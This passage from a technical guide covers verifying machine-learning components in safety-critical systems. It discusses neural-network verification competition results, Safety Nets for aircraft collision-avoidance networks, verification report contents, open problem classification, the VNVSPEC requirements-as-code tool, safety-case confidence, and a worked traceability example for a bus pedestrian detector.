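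Arief and colleagues stress that only a concrete violating input justifies a fail. The interval bounds for the pump's larger set included negative scores even though the network had no fault. If the hospital instead wanted ten minutes' warning, the network would fail. At 150 ml per hour, 20 ml lasts eight minutes, so the alarm should sound, but the score is −1. Anyone can confirm this by running the network on that rate and volume.

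An inconclusive proof needs more computing or a better method. More data can't settle it, because the network's weights and the property already determine whether the property holds. Engineers may also shrink the input set until the proof succeeds. If the smaller set no longer covers the requirement, this changes the requirement and needs the same approval as lowering a threshold.

Some requirements apply to many separate proofs. For instance, a classifier might have to resist small changes to at least 70% of its test images. The report then has to count the unfinished proofs separately, as two networks from the 2026 neural-network verification competition illustrate. The organisers' report, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, gives results for 10,000 images per network, with pixel changes of up to 2/255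 and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

| Network | Correct and proved robust | Out of time | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| Wide | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |

The results for both networks are inconclusive against a 70% threshold. The standard network has the higher proved share, but the wide network could be more robust if the remaining proofs succeeded.

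### What the tools can do

The competition's main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. A deliberately simple entry, which searched for counterexamples and then tried CROWN's bounds without splitting, solved 1,551.

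The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. A team can't read the 94% as its own chance of success, though, because participants choose the problems and some remove the easy ones. Some networks are also simplified. For example, the object-detection problems use a much smaller version of a well-known detector, with images of 52 by 52 pixels. Time limits were also short. Each property of an aircraft collision-avoidance system had a limit of 116 seconds, although some of these properties had originally taken days to verify.

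Verification tools have bugs too. The organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. They recorded none for Vibecheck or PyRAT. These counts are minimums, because for most problems nobody knows the right answer in advance. A false proof usually goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. One set of problems therefore contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find.

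A tool can answer "unsat" without having proved anything. One entrant, SobolBox, gave this answer when an extensive search found no violation, and its developer calls such answers unsound. A report therefore has to name the method as well as the result. For an important property, a second tool that shares no code with the first is worth running. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

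Counterexamples also need checking. Programs round numbers differently, so an input close to the boundary may violate a property in one program but not in another. The competition runs every reported counterexample through a fixed version of standard software and requires the input to lie exactly within the stated set. If the output violates the property only when the organisers allow an error of 0.0001, the tool gets its points, but the counterexample doesn't overturn another tool's proof. For a development team, the deployed model running on its own hardware is a better reference. If a counterexample for the trained model doesn't recur there, the verdict for the deployed model is inconclusive.

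### Safety Nets: checking every input on a grid

If a network has only a few inputs, engineers can divide each input's range into steps and run the network on every combination. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues did this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) for two simplified collision-avoidance systems, HCAS and VCAS. HCAS advises pilots to turn left or right, and VCAS advises them to climb or descend. Both use networks to compress large tables of advice, as PYCASX does.

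HCAS has 40 networks, one for each combination of eight times to closest approach and five previous advisories. Each network takes as input the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing and its relative heading. VCAS has nine networks, one for each previous advisory. Each takes the relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft and the time to closest approach.

The method has three steps:

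1. Run every grid point through the network and compare its advice with the original table.
2. Store each point where they differ in a small lookup table, along with the correct advice.
3. In flight, round the aircraft's situation to the nearest grid point and check the lookup table first. Use the network only if the point isn't there.

The combined system therefore matches the original table at every grid point.

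| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Grid points in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Points in the lookup tables, approximately | 7,500 | 814,000 |
| Combined size | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |
| Training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |
| Time per answer on a processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

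The original table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight computer may have 512 MB. Christensen and colleagues don't report how long the exhaustive check took. At the speeds in the table, one pass through all the points would take about 44 seconds for HCAS and 28 minutes for VCAS.

They trained and tested each network on the same data. This would normally invalidate a test, but here the data include every input on the grid, so there are no new cases to generalise to. On that basis, they argue that Safety Nets address a long list of EASA's objectives:

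| EASA objectives | Argument by Christensen and colleagues |
|---|---|
| LM-04 and LM-14, generalisation bounds | The gap on the grid is exactly zero |
| LM-09, LM-10 and IMP-11, performance and requirements | The check compares every grid point with the original table |
| LM-12 and IMP-09, stability | The grid includes normal, edge and corner cases |
| LM-13 and IMP-10, robustness | The grid covers difficult cases in the ODD, and range checks detect inputs outside it |
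| LM-16 and IMP-12, completeness | The number of points shows that none is missing |

The argument is strongest for LM-04, where the usual bounds for neural networks are too loose to be useful. It is weaker for stability, because correct advice at two neighbouring points can still differ, so a small sensor error could change what the pilot hears. For the IMP objectives, the team would have to repeat the check on the aircraft's computer. Different rounding there could make a network wrong at a new point, and the lookup table would have no correction for it.

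The guarantee also depends on the grid spacing. HCAS divides the bearing into steps of 9 degrees, so rounding can shift it by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 21,000 feet, that shifts the other aircraft's calculated position about 1,650 feet sideways. The original system blends the values of neighbouring points instead of rounding, so the two systems can give different advice between grid points. An earlier Safety Net from 2021 avoided this problem by using formal tools to prove agreement throughout 304,000 boxes, but only for fixed aircraft speeds and a time to closest approach of zero.

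HCAS also assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, whereas the full standard covers speeds up to about 1,000. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid for the full standard would have about 1.2 billion points per network, and they present their results as a demonstration of the method. The method can't work for cameras, because a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels has 8,112 input values, and even two brightness levels for each would give 2⁸¹¹² images to check.

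### When the property misses the requirement

A tool proves only the property in the query, which may differ from the requirement. The pump's larger set includes volumes only up to 10 ml. At 300 ml per hour, 20 ml lasts four minutes, so SW-31 requires an alarm there too, but the proof doesn't cover that case. A better property uses SW-31's five-minute limit directly. Five minutes or less remain whenever 6v ≤ 5r, which VNN-LIB can express as a single assertion. For flow rates from 10 to 300 ml per hour, the score is then at least r/3, which is positive, so the alarm sounds in every case that SW-31 covers within that range.

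A network that sounded the alarm all the time would also satisfy this property. The team needs a second property that requires silence, for example when eight minutes or more remain. The medical-image service has the same problem, since a network that gave every image a blur score of 1 would satisfy the proven property but never allow a diagnosis. The proof also does not cover images that are unsuitable for some reason other than blur.

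Typing errors can also produce a pass. If an engineer swaps the limits on the flow rate, the query requires a rate both above 300 and below 150 ml per hour. No such input exists, so the tool correctly returns "unsat" and the property appears to hold. To catch this, engineers can remove the assertion about the output and run the query again. The result should be "sat", with an example input that a reviewer can convert back into millilitres and check.

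### Small changes, rain and glare

For image networks, the property usually verified is that no small change to a test image alters the network's answer. A limit of 8/255 allows each pixel to change by about 3% of the brightness range. Glare can turn a dark pixel white, and a raindrop on the lens can hide part of a sign. Both changes far exceed the limit, so the proof does not cover them.

Properties about camera movement can be just as narrow. In the competition's MetaRoom problems, the camera moves by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers that distance in less than a millionth of a second. Larger movements would make the input sets bigger and the bounds looser.

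Another approach is to place a second network that generates realistic changes in front of the classifier and verify both together. The competition includes problems of this kind with slanted handwritten digits. Engineers could try the same with rain, but the proof would cover only rain that the generator can produce, so it wouldn't cover drops on the lens if the generator never produces them.

Each proof also covers only small changes to one image. If a tool proves robustness for 940 of 1,000 test images, 94% is still an estimate of the share of the car's camera images in use for which robustness would hold, and it needs a confidence bound like any other test result. The proofs are useful evidence of stability, but they can't replace tests on the rain and low-sun slices.

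### When the deployed model differs from the verified one

Most verification tools treat the network as a mathematical function computed with exact numbers, while the device rounds every result. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that rounding errors can invalidate a tool's guarantee. The size of these errors depends on the order of the calculations and on their precision. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision. They prove that correct bounds on the exact network's output may not contain the deployed network's output, and they found this weakness in every tool they tested.

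Compressing a network by storing its numbers with fewer digits makes the difference larger. Kushner, McCleeary and Brain (2026), in *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap*, found that the resulting errors were rare and hard to predict, but significant. Random tests could easily miss them.

Small changes in score matter most near the decision threshold, as with the stop-sign detector's borderline scores. At 10 ml per hour with five minutes left, the pump network's score is only 0.033, so a drop of 0.04 after conversion would silence the alarm even though the proof for the trained network is correct. At 300 ml per hour, the score is at least 1, and the alarm would still sound after the same drop.

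The most direct solution is to verify the converted model with a tool that accounts for its number format and order of calculation. Engineers can also prove a limit on how far the converted model's outputs can differ from the original's, then check that the margin is larger than that limit. VNN-LIB 2.0 supports such comparisons by allowing two networks with the same structure in one query. This works for reduced precision, but according to *SimCert* (2026), existing comparison tools can't handle pruning, which removes parts of the network. *MUC-G4* (2025) proposes reusing information from the original proof to speed up verification of the compressed network.

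### What a formal verification report must state

An assessor should be able to repeat the verification run from the report and see what the run did not cover. The record below is for the pump's alarm network. Its identifiers, tool and run time are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement ID | SW-31 |
| Property | FP-7: the alarm score is above zero whenever five minutes or less remain |
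| Query file | VNN-LIB 2.0, hash 83d0… |
| Input set | Flow rate from 10 to 300 ml per hour; volume from zero to the amount that lasts five minutes; v in units of 10 ml, r in units of 100 ml per hour |
| Model | Deployed version, hash a41c…, with its ONNX version |
| Tool | Name, version, settings and computer; complete method with branch and bound |
| Number format | 32-bit floating point in the pump; the tool's bounds allow for rounding in the pump's order of calculation |
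| Outcome | Proved; score at least 0.033 |
| Time | Limit 100 seconds; used 2 seconds |
| Check for an empty input set | Passed; example input 5 ml at 100 ml per hour |
| Not covered | Flow rates below 10 ml per hour; false alarms (see FP-8); errors in the volume and flow sensors |
| Verdict | Pass for FP-7 |

If the outcome is a counterexample, the record should include the exact input, the deployed model's output and the hardware that produced that output. For multiple properties, it should give the number proved, violated, unknown and timed out, and list the properties in each category. If it reports only the share proved, readers can't tell whether the rest are known faults or unfinished calculations.

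The "Not covered" field affects whether the requirement can be marked as verified. SW-31 applies to every flow rate the pump can deliver. If the pump can deliver 5 ml per hour, SW-31 remains inconclusive even though FP-7 has passed, until the team extends the proof or adds other evidence for the slower rates.

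## Writing the verification report

By the end of testing and proof, a team may have hundreds of evidence records. The verification report collects them so that someone outside the team can see which requirements the component meets, check the verdicts and decide whether to accept any shortfall.

ECSS (2018), the body that writes standards for European space projects, requires a report for every planned test, analysis, inspection and design review. It expects the conclusions of a design-review report to list the requirements, the documents used, and every conformance or deviation with a signature and date, and to include a judgement on whether verification is finished. A report on an ML component needs all of this, plus the exact versions of the model and data.

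### Identifying what the team tested

The opening page identifies everything that could change the results. This example is for an invented lane detector:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Report | VR-12, version 1.0, 14 October 2026 |
| Requirements | Baseline 5, approved 3 August 2026 |
| Model | Deployed version, hash c81f…, converted from trained model 27ab… |
| Configuration | Detector alone, without the lane tracker |
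| Computer | The car's own, with hardware and software versions |
| Test data | TSD-9, hash 44d2…, filmed on drives kept out of training |
| Labelling rules | LAB-5, version 3 |
| Scoring program | Version 2.4, checked on 50 clips with known answers |
| Test dates | 7 to 25 September 2026 |
| Testers, reviewer, approver | Names, employers, signatures and dates |

A reader can use the dates to confirm that the team fixed its thresholds before testing. The scoring program contains the rule for how close a reported line must be to the painted one to count as found, and a looser rule would raise every score. ECSS requires teams to validate all verification tools for their intended use.

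The configuration entry stops a team from presenting the best results of different systems as if they came from one. On the final test data, SMIRK's pedestrian detector alone made 0.21% false detections per image, above its 0.1% limit. Adding the safety cage cut this to 0.015% but raised the share of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%. Borg and colleagues print the results for both configurations side by side, so readers can see that neither achieved 0.18% and 0.015% together.

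### A sample results table

The invented parent requirement, LC-7, is that the detector shall give the lane tracker usable marking positions throughout the ODD. The team has derived five model requirements from it. Each clip counts as one case, and the 95% bounds are one-sided and calculated with the exact binomial method.

| Requirement | Threshold | Result | Verdict | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
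| LD-1: find markings in clear daylight | Recall of at least 0.910 | 940 of 1,000 clips; bounds 0.926 and 0.952 | Pass | ER-501 |
| LD-2: find markings in rain | Recall of at least 0.910 | 920 of 1,000 clips; bounds 0.904 and 0.934 | Inconclusive | ER-502, PR-40 |
| LD-3: find markings in low sun | Recall of at least 0.910 | 880 of 1,000 clips; bounds 0.862 and 0.897 | Fail | ER-503, PR-41 |
| LD-4: do not lose both markings for 94 frames in a row | At most 0.5% of clips | 0 of 600 clips; upper bound 0.498% | Pass | ER-504 |
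| LD-5: a brightness change of up to 2% shall not move a reported marking by more than 10 cm | Every image in reference set RS-2 | 188 of 200 images proved, 0 violated, 12 out of time | Inconclusive | ER-505, PR-42 |

An outsider can repeat the judgement on LD-2 in a spreadsheet, using 920, 1,000 and the stated method. The threshold of 0.910 lies between the two resulting bounds. If the row gave only "92%, requirement met", the reader could not tell that the verdict was wrong.

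For the test itself to be repeatable, ER-502 must also identify the model, test set and scoring program by hash or version. It must list the result for every clip so that a reviewer can examine the 80 missed markings. For LD-5, the record must list the 12 unfinished images, along with the other contents of a formal proof report. Agogino and colleagues define evidence as an artefact together with statements about it that others can verify, so a folder of log files is not evidence until it is accompanied by such statements.

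Raw counts also expose clerical errors. For the same configuration, Borg and colleagues give 2,972 missed pedestrians within 50 metres in one table and 2,927 in another. Hits and misses have to total 87,012 pedestrians both with and without the safety cage, and only 2,927 gives that total. Both counts come to 3.2% of the images, so a reader given only the percentage would not have noticed the error.

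### Open problems

Three of the five rows need follow-up, and the report has to explain how serious each problem is. Aviation has a method for this. EASA's *AMC 20-189 The Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2020) deals with problems that are still open when a manufacturer seeks approval. It sorts them into four classes, in order of priority:

- Significant: the problem could lead to a major, hazardous or catastrophic failure, or affect compliance with the operating rules.
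- Functional: it could affect a function, without such consequences.
- Process: the team departed from its plans or standards in a way that cannot affect safety or function.
- Life-cycle data: a document or other project record is deficient.

A problem goes into the highest class that applies. The FAA's *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022) uses the same classes. Both documents are voluntary.

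EASA excludes incompletely verified requirements from the Process class, because nobody knows yet whether the problem affects safety. An inconclusive verdict is therefore at least Functional. Suppose the lane-detector team planned 2,300 rain clips and had time for only 1,000. Although the shortfall is a departure from the plan, LD-2 is still at least Functional, and it is Significant if missed markings in rain could take the car out of its lane.

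EASA expects each open problem to be described in terms that the people affected can understand, along with the item concerned, the conditions under which the problem occurs, its class and any related problems. For a Significant problem, it also expects the mitigations and operating restrictions. The entry for PR-41 could state that model c81f… detects too few markings when the sun is within 15 degrees of the camera's line of sight, that the problem is Significant, and that the car will switch off lane centring in those conditions. It should also list PR-40 as a related problem, since wet roads reflect the sun and the two problems may share a cause.

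### Who checks and who signs

According to NASA's handbook, the developer of a product often verifies it, with the customer and end user taking part, and quality assurance staff are critical to the work. AMLAS requires the team to provide evidence that verification of the model was independent of its development.

Some parts of a verification report may be independent while others are not. Engineers from a separate company tested SMIRK's model, but the paper's first three authors met to decide whether two of the system-level tests had passed. All three worked for Semcon or RISE, the organisations that had developed the model. Nothing suggests that they judged wrongly, but an assessor should be able to see from the signature page that they were not independent, which is why the sample includes signatories' employers.

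A signature block can be short. The one in the safety-argument report by Bloomfield and colleagues lists a reference number, the status, four dated versions with their review numbers, and the names of the verifier and approver. The approver was also an author, which may be fine for a research report but would be a weakness in a test report.

### Why a parent can fail when its children pass

Even if the team solves all three problems and every row becomes a pass, LC-7 will still not be met. It applies throughout the ODD, which includes driving at night, and none of the five requirements covers night driving.

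Hawkins and colleagues include two separate claims in the AMLAS argument: that the model satisfies its safety requirements, and that those requirements are a valid development of the system's requirements. Test results support only the first claim, so the second needs its own evidence from expert review or simulation. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly require a "side claim" to justify each breakdown of requirements, and they ask whether the lower requirements are well defined, complete and valid.

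Borg and colleagues verify SMIRK's top-level safety requirement by testing all the requirements beneath it. SMIRK passed all 25 pedestrian scenarios, including the two that ended in collisions, because the criterion was only that it begins to brake. In one of those collisions, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second before hitting them. Passing this criterion therefore doesn't support a claim that SMIRK prevents collisions. A requirement on the speed at impact would have revealed this.

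The parent's row should thus summarize the rows below it, link to the argument for the breakdown, and include a test of the parent itself where possible. If a requirement relies on several methods, such as tests for LD-1 and proof for LD-5, ECSS's *Verification report (VRPT)* (2009) calls for a separate report on how the methods were combined to reach the objective.

### Strict roll-up and justified shortfalls

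The simplest way to combine verdicts is strict roll-up, in which one failing verdict fails the whole. Under this rule, the sample detector fails because of LD-3. A computer can apply the rule, and nobody can argue a bad result away. But strict roll-up gives a minor shortfall the same weight as a dangerous one, which encourages teams to write fewer or weaker requirements. It can also fail a system that is safe because another part compensates for the weak part.

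The alternative is to accept a shortfall for stated reasons. ECSS expects a product to meet its specified margins "with the agreed deviations and waivers". EASA allows a Significant problem to remain open at approval only if mitigation or justification makes its effect on safety acceptable.

Accepting a failed requirement shouldn't change its verdict. LD-3 stays a fail, and a separate entry records why it was accepted, the restriction, the evidence that the restriction works, who accepted it and the model version covered. Here the restriction is the automatic switch-off, which needs its own requirement and tests. If the car recognises low sun only 90% of the time, it will still steer using the detector in the other 10% of low-sun cases. Because the team would now rely on individual slices, it also needs stricter bounds for LD-1, which still passes.

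The developers should not grant the acceptance themselves. Under ECSS rules, a control board with members from both supplier and customer assesses the verification, and the customer's contractual authority approves its conclusions. EASA also lets a supplier count a mitigation that someone else controls only after validating it with that party. The company that makes the lane detector therefore can't rely on the switch-off until the carmaker confirms it. If the seriousness of a problem depends on the installation, the supplier must assume the worse class. The owner of a stakeholder expectation must also approve any shortfall that weakens it.

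If nobody will accept the shortfall, the team goes back to the data, the training or the requirements. *AMLAS* uses this loop for supervised models, and *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) keeps the same loop for models that learn by trial and error.

### VNVSPEC and other requirements-as-code tools

ECSS's *Verification control document (VCD)* (2009) describes a continually updated table of how and when the team plans to verify each requirement and when it actually does. Keeping such a table current by hand is slow. Arief and colleagues built VNVSPEC, an open-source Python framework, to compile the table from files stored beside the code, an approach known as requirements as code.

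VNVSPEC puts what users need in tier 1, refined requirements with a metric and threshold in tier 2, and tests and proofs in tier 3. In the lane example, LC-7 would be in tier 1 and LD-1 in tier 2. A `derives_from` link connects LD-1 to LC-7, a `verifies` link connects evidence to LD-1, and a `maps_to_standard` link can connect a requirement to a clause of a standard such as ISO/PAS 8800. The framework rejects circular chains. It can create `verifies` links by scanning the project for requirement IDs, but people have to write the `derives_from` links.

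Each evidence record identifies the requirement and the kind of verification, such as test, simulation or formal proof. It also holds a verdict (pass, fail or inconclusive), a timestamp, and details such as measured values. VNVSPEC collects results rather than running the tests itself. The results come from a plugin for the testing tool pytest, result files in the common JUnit format, a wrapper for custom scripts, and adapters for machine-learning models.

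By default, the report fails if any record fails. If none fails, it is inconclusive when any record is inconclusive or there are no records. Otherwise it passes.

Arief and colleagues applied VNVSPEC to its own specification of 36 requirements. The report released with version 0.3.2 had passing evidence for 33 of them, and the tests for the other three passed when the developers reran them. This shows that the format can describe a real software project, but not that the checks catch defects, because the project's history records no change that the checks blocked or reversed.

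With 10,000 artificial requirements on a two-core machine, the median times were:

| Operation | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Construct, validate and roll up | 0.002 |
| Build the trace graph | 0.118 |
| Check the wording of every requirement | 0.352 |
| Save to a YAML text file | 5.42 |
| Load from a YAML text file | 10.2 |

These times are short enough for a team to run the checks at every change, but the wording checks are only a first filter. When Arief and colleagues planted faults in the 36 requirements, the checker flagged every missing acceptance criterion but none of the 36 cases where they had added a second "shall" clause. It flagged "fast and user-friendly" in 17 cases, and only because of the word "and".

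They also compared VNVSPEC with four older tools, using each tool's documentation. Doorstop links text files into a tree of documents. StrictDoc and OpenFastTrace trace requirements to markers in source code, and Sphinx-Needs manages requirements within a documentation system.

| Capability | Doorstop | StrictDoc | OpenFastTrace | Sphinx-Needs | VNVSPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links between requirements and code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Extension | Yes |
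| Detection of suspect or outdated links | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Test results imported as evidence | – | Experimental | – | Extension | Yes |
| Evidence other than tests, with three verdicts | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Rules for the wording of requirements | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Catalogues of standards; compliance and safety-case exports | – | – | – | – | Yes |

A dash means the documentation doesn't mention the capability. For an ML component, the most serious gap in VNVSPEC is that it doesn't detect suspect links, since retraining makes every verdict suspect. A team using VNVSPEC would have to add its own check that each record's model hash matches the current model.

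*ReqToCode* protects the links differently. It generates a small piece of code for each requirement, which developers then refer to in their functions and tests. If someone removes the requirement, the program no longer builds. This prevents dead links, but a successful build does not show that the model meets its thresholds.

### Reports that look complete but are wrong

Arief and colleagues are open about VNVSPEC's limits, and several of them could mislead a reader who trusts a full table.

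In VNVSPEC, a requirement's verdict doesn't affect the verdicts of the requirements linked to it. If the team attaches one successful drive in sunshine to LC-7, the row for LC-7 shows a pass even though LD-3 beneath it fails. The overall verdict is still a fail, but a manager who reads only the tier 1 rows won't see why. In the medical-image example from Arief and colleagues, the user requirement has no test of its own, so the report stays inconclusive even if every requirement below it passes. A hurried team could remove the inconclusive verdict by attaching almost any test to the user requirement.

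VNVSPEC regenerates most evidence whenever the automated tests run, but it can't regenerate evidence from tests on physical hardware, and old evidence never expires. If the team ran LD-4 on a test track in March and retrained the model in June, the March record would still count as a pass. Arief and colleagues plan to limit the age of evidence, which would help with worn sensors or changed roads. Comparing hashes would catch a model retrained the day after the test, which an age limit would miss.

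The default model adapters in version 0.3.2 record a pass without checking the acceptance criteria, so LD-3 would pass whether the model found 880 markings or none. Projects have to supply their own verdict logic. They can catch the mistake by running a deliberately useless model, such as one that never reports a marking, and confirming that the report records a fail.

VNVSPEC can also compare the reports from two versions of a project, but the comparison omits requirements that changed from pass to inconclusive. If a software update causes the rain test to be skipped, the comparison will show no regression. Arief and colleagues haven't measured how much work the framework saves, and no independent team has reported using it.

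Headline counts can also mislead. vnvspec's *Assessment Summary* (2026), an automatically generated report on version 0.3.0, opens with 37 passed, 0 failed and 7 inconclusive. It covers only 33 requirements, so the 37 must be evidence records. In the table below the headline, 22 requirements pass and 11 are inconclusive, four of them because they have no evidence. Five of the 11 have the highest priority. The overall verdict of inconclusive is correct, but somebody who copied only "37 passed, 0 failed" into a slide would give the impression that every requirement had passed.

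Coverage figures have a similar weakness. BMW Software Engineering's *tracing core html report* (2026) specifies a report with the percentage of requirements that have at least one test. All five requirements for the lane detector have evidence linked to them, so a similar count would be 100%, although only two pass. The figure helps find untested requirements, but it should never appear without the verdicts.

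### From the report to the safety case

The verification report is one input to the safety case, the argument that the whole system is acceptably safe. Engineers often draw this argument in Goal Structuring Notation, with claims in rectangles and evidence in circles.

For the lane detector, the top rectangle contains the claim that the detector satisfies LC-7 on the stated highways. Notes beside it identify the ODD and model c81f…. Two lines lead down from the top rectangle. The left one goes to the claim that LD-1 to LD-5 are a valid breakdown of LC-7, with a circle below it for the simulations and expert review. The right one goes to the claim that the model meets all five requirements. That claim branches into one rectangle per requirement, each with a circle below it for its evidence record.

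AMLAS adds three more claims under each test result: the test data are sufficient, the test computer is representative of the car's, and the testers were independent. The report's opening page supplies much of the evidence for these claims. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) automates part of the work for proofs by turning structured requirements into formal properties, running verification tools and inserting the results into the safety case.

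The rectangle for LD-3 has no support because its record shows a failure. If the carmaker accepts the shortfall, the engineers replace that rectangle with the claim that lane centring never operates in low sun, supported by tests of the switch-off. They also have to narrow the top claim, because in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026), a claim that depends on an assumption stays conditional on it all the way up the argument. The top claim becomes "the detector satisfies LC-7, provided that the car switches off lane centring in low sun".

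To state the claim without the condition, the engineers have to account for their doubt that the condition holds. Suppose they are 95% confident in the claim if the switch-off works, 90% confident that the switch-off works, and assume the claim is false if it doesn't. Their confidence in the unconditional claim is then 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%.

Doubts also accumulate across claims. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) multiplies the confidence in the lower claims if they are independent and together imply the parent claim. Otherwise, it adds the doubts, which is more cautious. Five claims at 95% confidence each give 77% by multiplication and 75% by adding doubts. A sixth claim at 95%, for driving at night, would lower the results to 74% and 70%.

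*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that a more thorough safety case can get a lower confidence score than a careless one. The lane-detector team, for example, could raise its score by leaving out night driving. *Assurance 2.0* suggests a better use for such scores. The team can vary the confidence in each claim to see which one most affects the result, and so where more evidence would help.

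## What traceability adds when failures are statistical

Building a full set of trace links takes a lot of work, and retraining a model makes many of them suspect. In conventional software, the links are useful when something fails, because an engineer can follow them from a failed test to a requirement and on to a few lines of code. The benefit is less obvious when the component is a trained model that everyone expects to fail at some rate.

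### The case against tracing a model

When a stop-sign detector misses a sign, the trace links lead to the whole model, then to a training run and hundreds of thousands of images, but not to the reason for the miss. An engineer has to study the image and the network's response to it to find that reason, which doesn't require any links. If the requirement allows the detector to miss 2% of signs, a single miss may not matter.

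A complete table of requirements and results can also hide a poor test set, as it did for SMIRK's pedestrian detector, whose test images showed only three simulated people. A link between a requirement and a test shows that somebody ran the test, but not that the test data resembled real use, so an assessor may mistake a full table for thorough testing.

The National Academies count requirements tracing among the traditional checks that may not be enough for ML components. They expect interpretability, measures of uncertainty and monitoring during use to become more important. One practitioner interviewed by Habibullah and colleagues thought that breaking requirements down in the classical way could not capture an autonomous vehicle's behaviour. If so, a trace covers only the behaviour that somebody wrote down. Another warned that something slightly off in an ML system can completely degrade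 the whole system, so engineers can't easily predict the effect of a small data fault by following trace links.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report a related objection from the FAA, which is concerned that the draft joint standard, ED-324, emphasises development processes over the evaluation of the deployed artefact. If two cars run the same model file, both will miss the same signs, even if one developer has kept records of every data set, training run and review and the other has lost them all. It seems to follow that an assessor should spend much more of the available time testing the file than reading about how the developer made it.

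### Why a test result needs a history

The two cars would fail equally often, but the assessor would know less about the second. Without its developer's records, nobody can tell whether the test images were also in the training set, and if they were, a good score would mean little. The assessor therefore needs the model's history to interpret even a test of the deployed model.

When a target is too strict to test directly, as the one for lane centring is, the argument that the system meets it also depends partly on written justifications. A developer who has lost those can report an error rate but can't show how much of the permitted risk it accounts for.

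The FAA's own approach also needs trace links, because applicants must provide specific evidence for their requirements on its six characteristics. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, under the FAA's AI roadmap, certification will require showing that AI decisions are traceable to requirements. The FAA's objection is therefore best read as a demand about where to concentrate evidence. A team can meet much of it by testing the deployed model separately and keeping separate evidence records for it.

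Writing the justifications down also lets other people challenge them. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend recording doubts in the safety argument as "defeaters". A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt it. Reviewers can look for defeaters by building a counter-case to refute the claim, but only if they can see the assumptions.

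### An invented example: nine misses in 3,000

Suppose a city bus has a camera-based detector that finds people on pedestrian crossings so that the bus can brake for them. Requirement MR-61, derived from the hazard of the bus hitting someone on a crossing (HZ-7), allows the detector to miss one person in 1,000. Its rationale is that the driver brakes in time for 99% of the people the detector misses, so both will fail in one encounter in 100,000, which is the permitted limit.

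After two months the service log shows nine misses in 3,000 encounters. The log comes from cameras at the crossings, because the bus can't record people it never detected. At the permitted rate the team would expect three misses. The chance of nine or more is

1 − Σ C(3000, i) · 0.001ⁱ · 0.999³⁰⁰⁰⁻ⁱ ≈ 0.004, summed from i = 0 to 8

or about 0.4%. The 95% lower bound on the miss rate is 0.16%, which is above the limit of 0.1%, so the claim that the detector meets MR-61 is in serious doubt. The team should treat the 0.4% with some caution if it has been checking the log every week, since each check is another chance of a false alarm.

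Seven of the nine misses happened in rain at dusk:

| Conditions | Encounters | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain at dusk | 150 | 7 | 4.7% |
| All others | 2,850 | 2 | 0.07% |

If misses were equally likely in all conditions, the chance that at least seven of nine would fall in this 5% of encounters is about 1 in 39 million. The team noticed the group only after seeing the errors. But even if it had searched 200 slices of this size, the chance of finding such a cluster in any of them would be at most about 1 in 190,000, so the failure is almost certainly systematic.

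So far the team has needed only a good log and a known limit. Next it follows the links from MR-61:

| Link | What the team finds |
|---|---|
| To the evidence record | Pass: 4 misses in 10,000 test encounters, with an upper bound of 0.092% |
| From there to the test set | Only 12 of the 10,000 encounters were in rain at dusk |
| To data requirement DR-19 | "At least 30,000 training images of pedestrians in rain, by day and by night" |
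| From there to the training set | 31,000 images in rain, of which 90 show dusk |
| To hazard HZ-7 | The driver is assumed to brake in time for 99% of missed people |

The testers calculated the original pass correctly. But rain at dusk made up only 0.12% of the test encounters, compared with 5% of those in service, and a detector that misses 4.7% of people in those conditions has a 56% chance of finding all 12 in the test set. Critics of tracing warn that a complete row can rest on a poor test set, as the row for MR-61 did. Although the links didn't prevent the mistake, the team found it by following them.

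The training set satisfies DR-19 as written because whoever wrote "by day and by night" didn't think of dusk, so the fault may lie in the data requirement. The team can search for the same wording in other requirements and might find it in the one for snow. The team can also look up which other models used this training set.

The link to HZ-7 is more urgent. With the observed misses and the assumed driver, both fail in three encounters in 100,000, or three times the limit. But drivers also see badly in rain at dusk. If they brake in time for only 90% of missed people in those conditions, the figure becomes

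(7 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.01) / 3,000 = 24 in 100,000

which is 24 times the limit. In the terms used by Bloomfield and colleagues, the nine misses are a rebutting defeater for the claim that the detector meets MR-61, and the driver's poor view is an undercutting defeater for the argument that MR-61 keeps people safe. The drivers did brake in time in all nine cases, but nine successes rule out only success rates below about 72%. The bus company has good reason to stop relying on the detector in rain at dusk until the team has fixed it.

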